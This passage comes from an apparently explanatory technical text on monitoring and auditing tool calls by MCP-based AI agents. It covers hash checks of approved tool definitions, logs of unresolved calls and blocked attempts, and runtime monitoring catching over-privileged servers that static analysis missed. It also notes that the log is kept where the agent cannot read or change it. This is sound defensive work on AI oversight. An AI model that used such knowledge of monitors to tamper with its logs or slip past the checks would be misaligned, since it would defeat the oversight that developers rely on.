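| Unresolved calls | `getattr(tools, name)(topic)`, which may run any of three tools |
| Assumptions about libraries | This version of `json` has no outside effects |
| Calls during the run | `search_web` allowed, `send_email` blocked, with times and arguments |

*A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026) requires, among other things, that a tool's definition at each call be identical to the one the user approved. A monitor can check this by comparing hashes. A hash is a short value computed from a file, and in practice it changes whenever the file does. For a remote server, the monitor can compare only the description the server sends, unless the server also provides attestation.

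Recording the unresolved calls and assumptions lets an auditor later find which lists were wrong. If a library labelled harmless turns out to be able to send data, the auditor can search the records for every list that relied on that label.

The record should include the calls made during the run because static analysis can miss them. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026) tested static analysis and runtime monitoring on nine deliberately vulnerable servers. Static analysis flagged the two written in Python but none of the seven in JavaScript, while runtime monitoring flagged all nine. The sandbox in *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) also logs the requests that tools send to outside services, with their parameters and authorisation steps. These details can include passwords, so the developer should mask secrets and store the log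 where the agent can't read or change it.

An audit log can't undo a call that has already sent an email, so *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) combines the log with a check before each call. If the log includes blocked attempts, it also helps the developer correct the list, because it shows which functions the analyser missed and which permissions no run has used so far.
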